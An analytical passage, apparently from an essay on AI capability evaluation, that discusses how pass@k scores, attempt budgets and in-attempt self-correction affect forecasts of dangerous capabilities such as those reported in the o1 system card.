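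Any score is hard to use as a forecast unless evaluators also report the number of attempts, the rule for counting them and the budget for each. The o1 system card gives the number and the rule for most of its agent and question-answering tests. For hacking, it also gives a limit of 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, but it reports only the combined results of 12 attempts. Readers therefore can't tell whether o1-preview solved the successful challenges almost every time or only once. With the average success rate as well, they could have seen how much of the score came from repeated attempts.

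### Were evaluators prepared?

By September 2024 evaluators had most of the ideas they needed. Anthropic's rule was to treat a 10% success rate as a sign that a much higher rate was within reach. Davidson and colleagues had described training a model on its own checked solutions and proposed a margin for later improvements. Villalobos and Atkinson had told evaluators to use more computation on current models to see what future models would do. METR had warned about an unforeseen general improvement in reasoning.

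Pass@k is useful to a forecaster if the developer has an oracle to pick out correct answers during training, because the trained model can then answer new questions without one. Evaluators who dismissed pass@k because of the selection gap overlooked this. Their objection was reasonable for someone using the model without an oracle. Codex-S had a large selection gap on HumanEval, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to be easy to check.

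Pass@k was also largely confined to code and mathematics. One defense is that RLVR works best in the same fields, because both need an automatic way to check answers. Rare successes were therefore easiest to count where training was most likely to make them common. This defense is weaker for dangerous capabilities. The o1 system card's biology results came largely from experts and multiple-choice questions, and RLVR on mathematics might improve a model's reasoning about biology without anyone having measured its rare successes there. Evaluators would have had to infer the biology risk from results in other fields.

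Cost was another obstacle. Ten or twelve attempts could not reliably find successes that occurred once in 100, and hundreds of attempts at day-long tasks would have used up much of an evaluation budget. Testing each step of a task separately is cheaper. In Wang and colleagues' five-step problem, the model solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts, but it completes a single step 30% of the time, so ten attempts at that step would include a success 97% of the time. An evaluator could learn from a few dozen short tests that the model could already do each step. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether the model could combine the steps over a long task, which is often what such evaluations need to measure.

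The most serious weakness of pass@k is that it measures success over independent attempts, while reasoning models can detect and correct mistakes within an attempt. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024, so pass@100 is only about 9%. If the model can detect a wrong step and try each step up to four times, it will get each step right 94% of the time and solve the whole problem 52% of the time. This takes about 19 step attempts on average, far less work than 100 complete solutions. An evaluator relying on pass@100 would therefore have underestimated a model that had learned to check its own work.

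That example assumes reliable checking, which earlier models often lacked. In the Weaver paper, models that verified 100 of their own samples did slightly worse than if they had submitted the first one. Evaluators before o1 therefore had some reason to doubt that longer thinking would help as much as it did. METR had suggested giving the model ten times the budget, to spend on retries or a single long attempt, which would have tested this more directly than pass@k. But METR suggested this only for tasks where one success was enough, and its agents at the time rarely made good use of much larger budgets.
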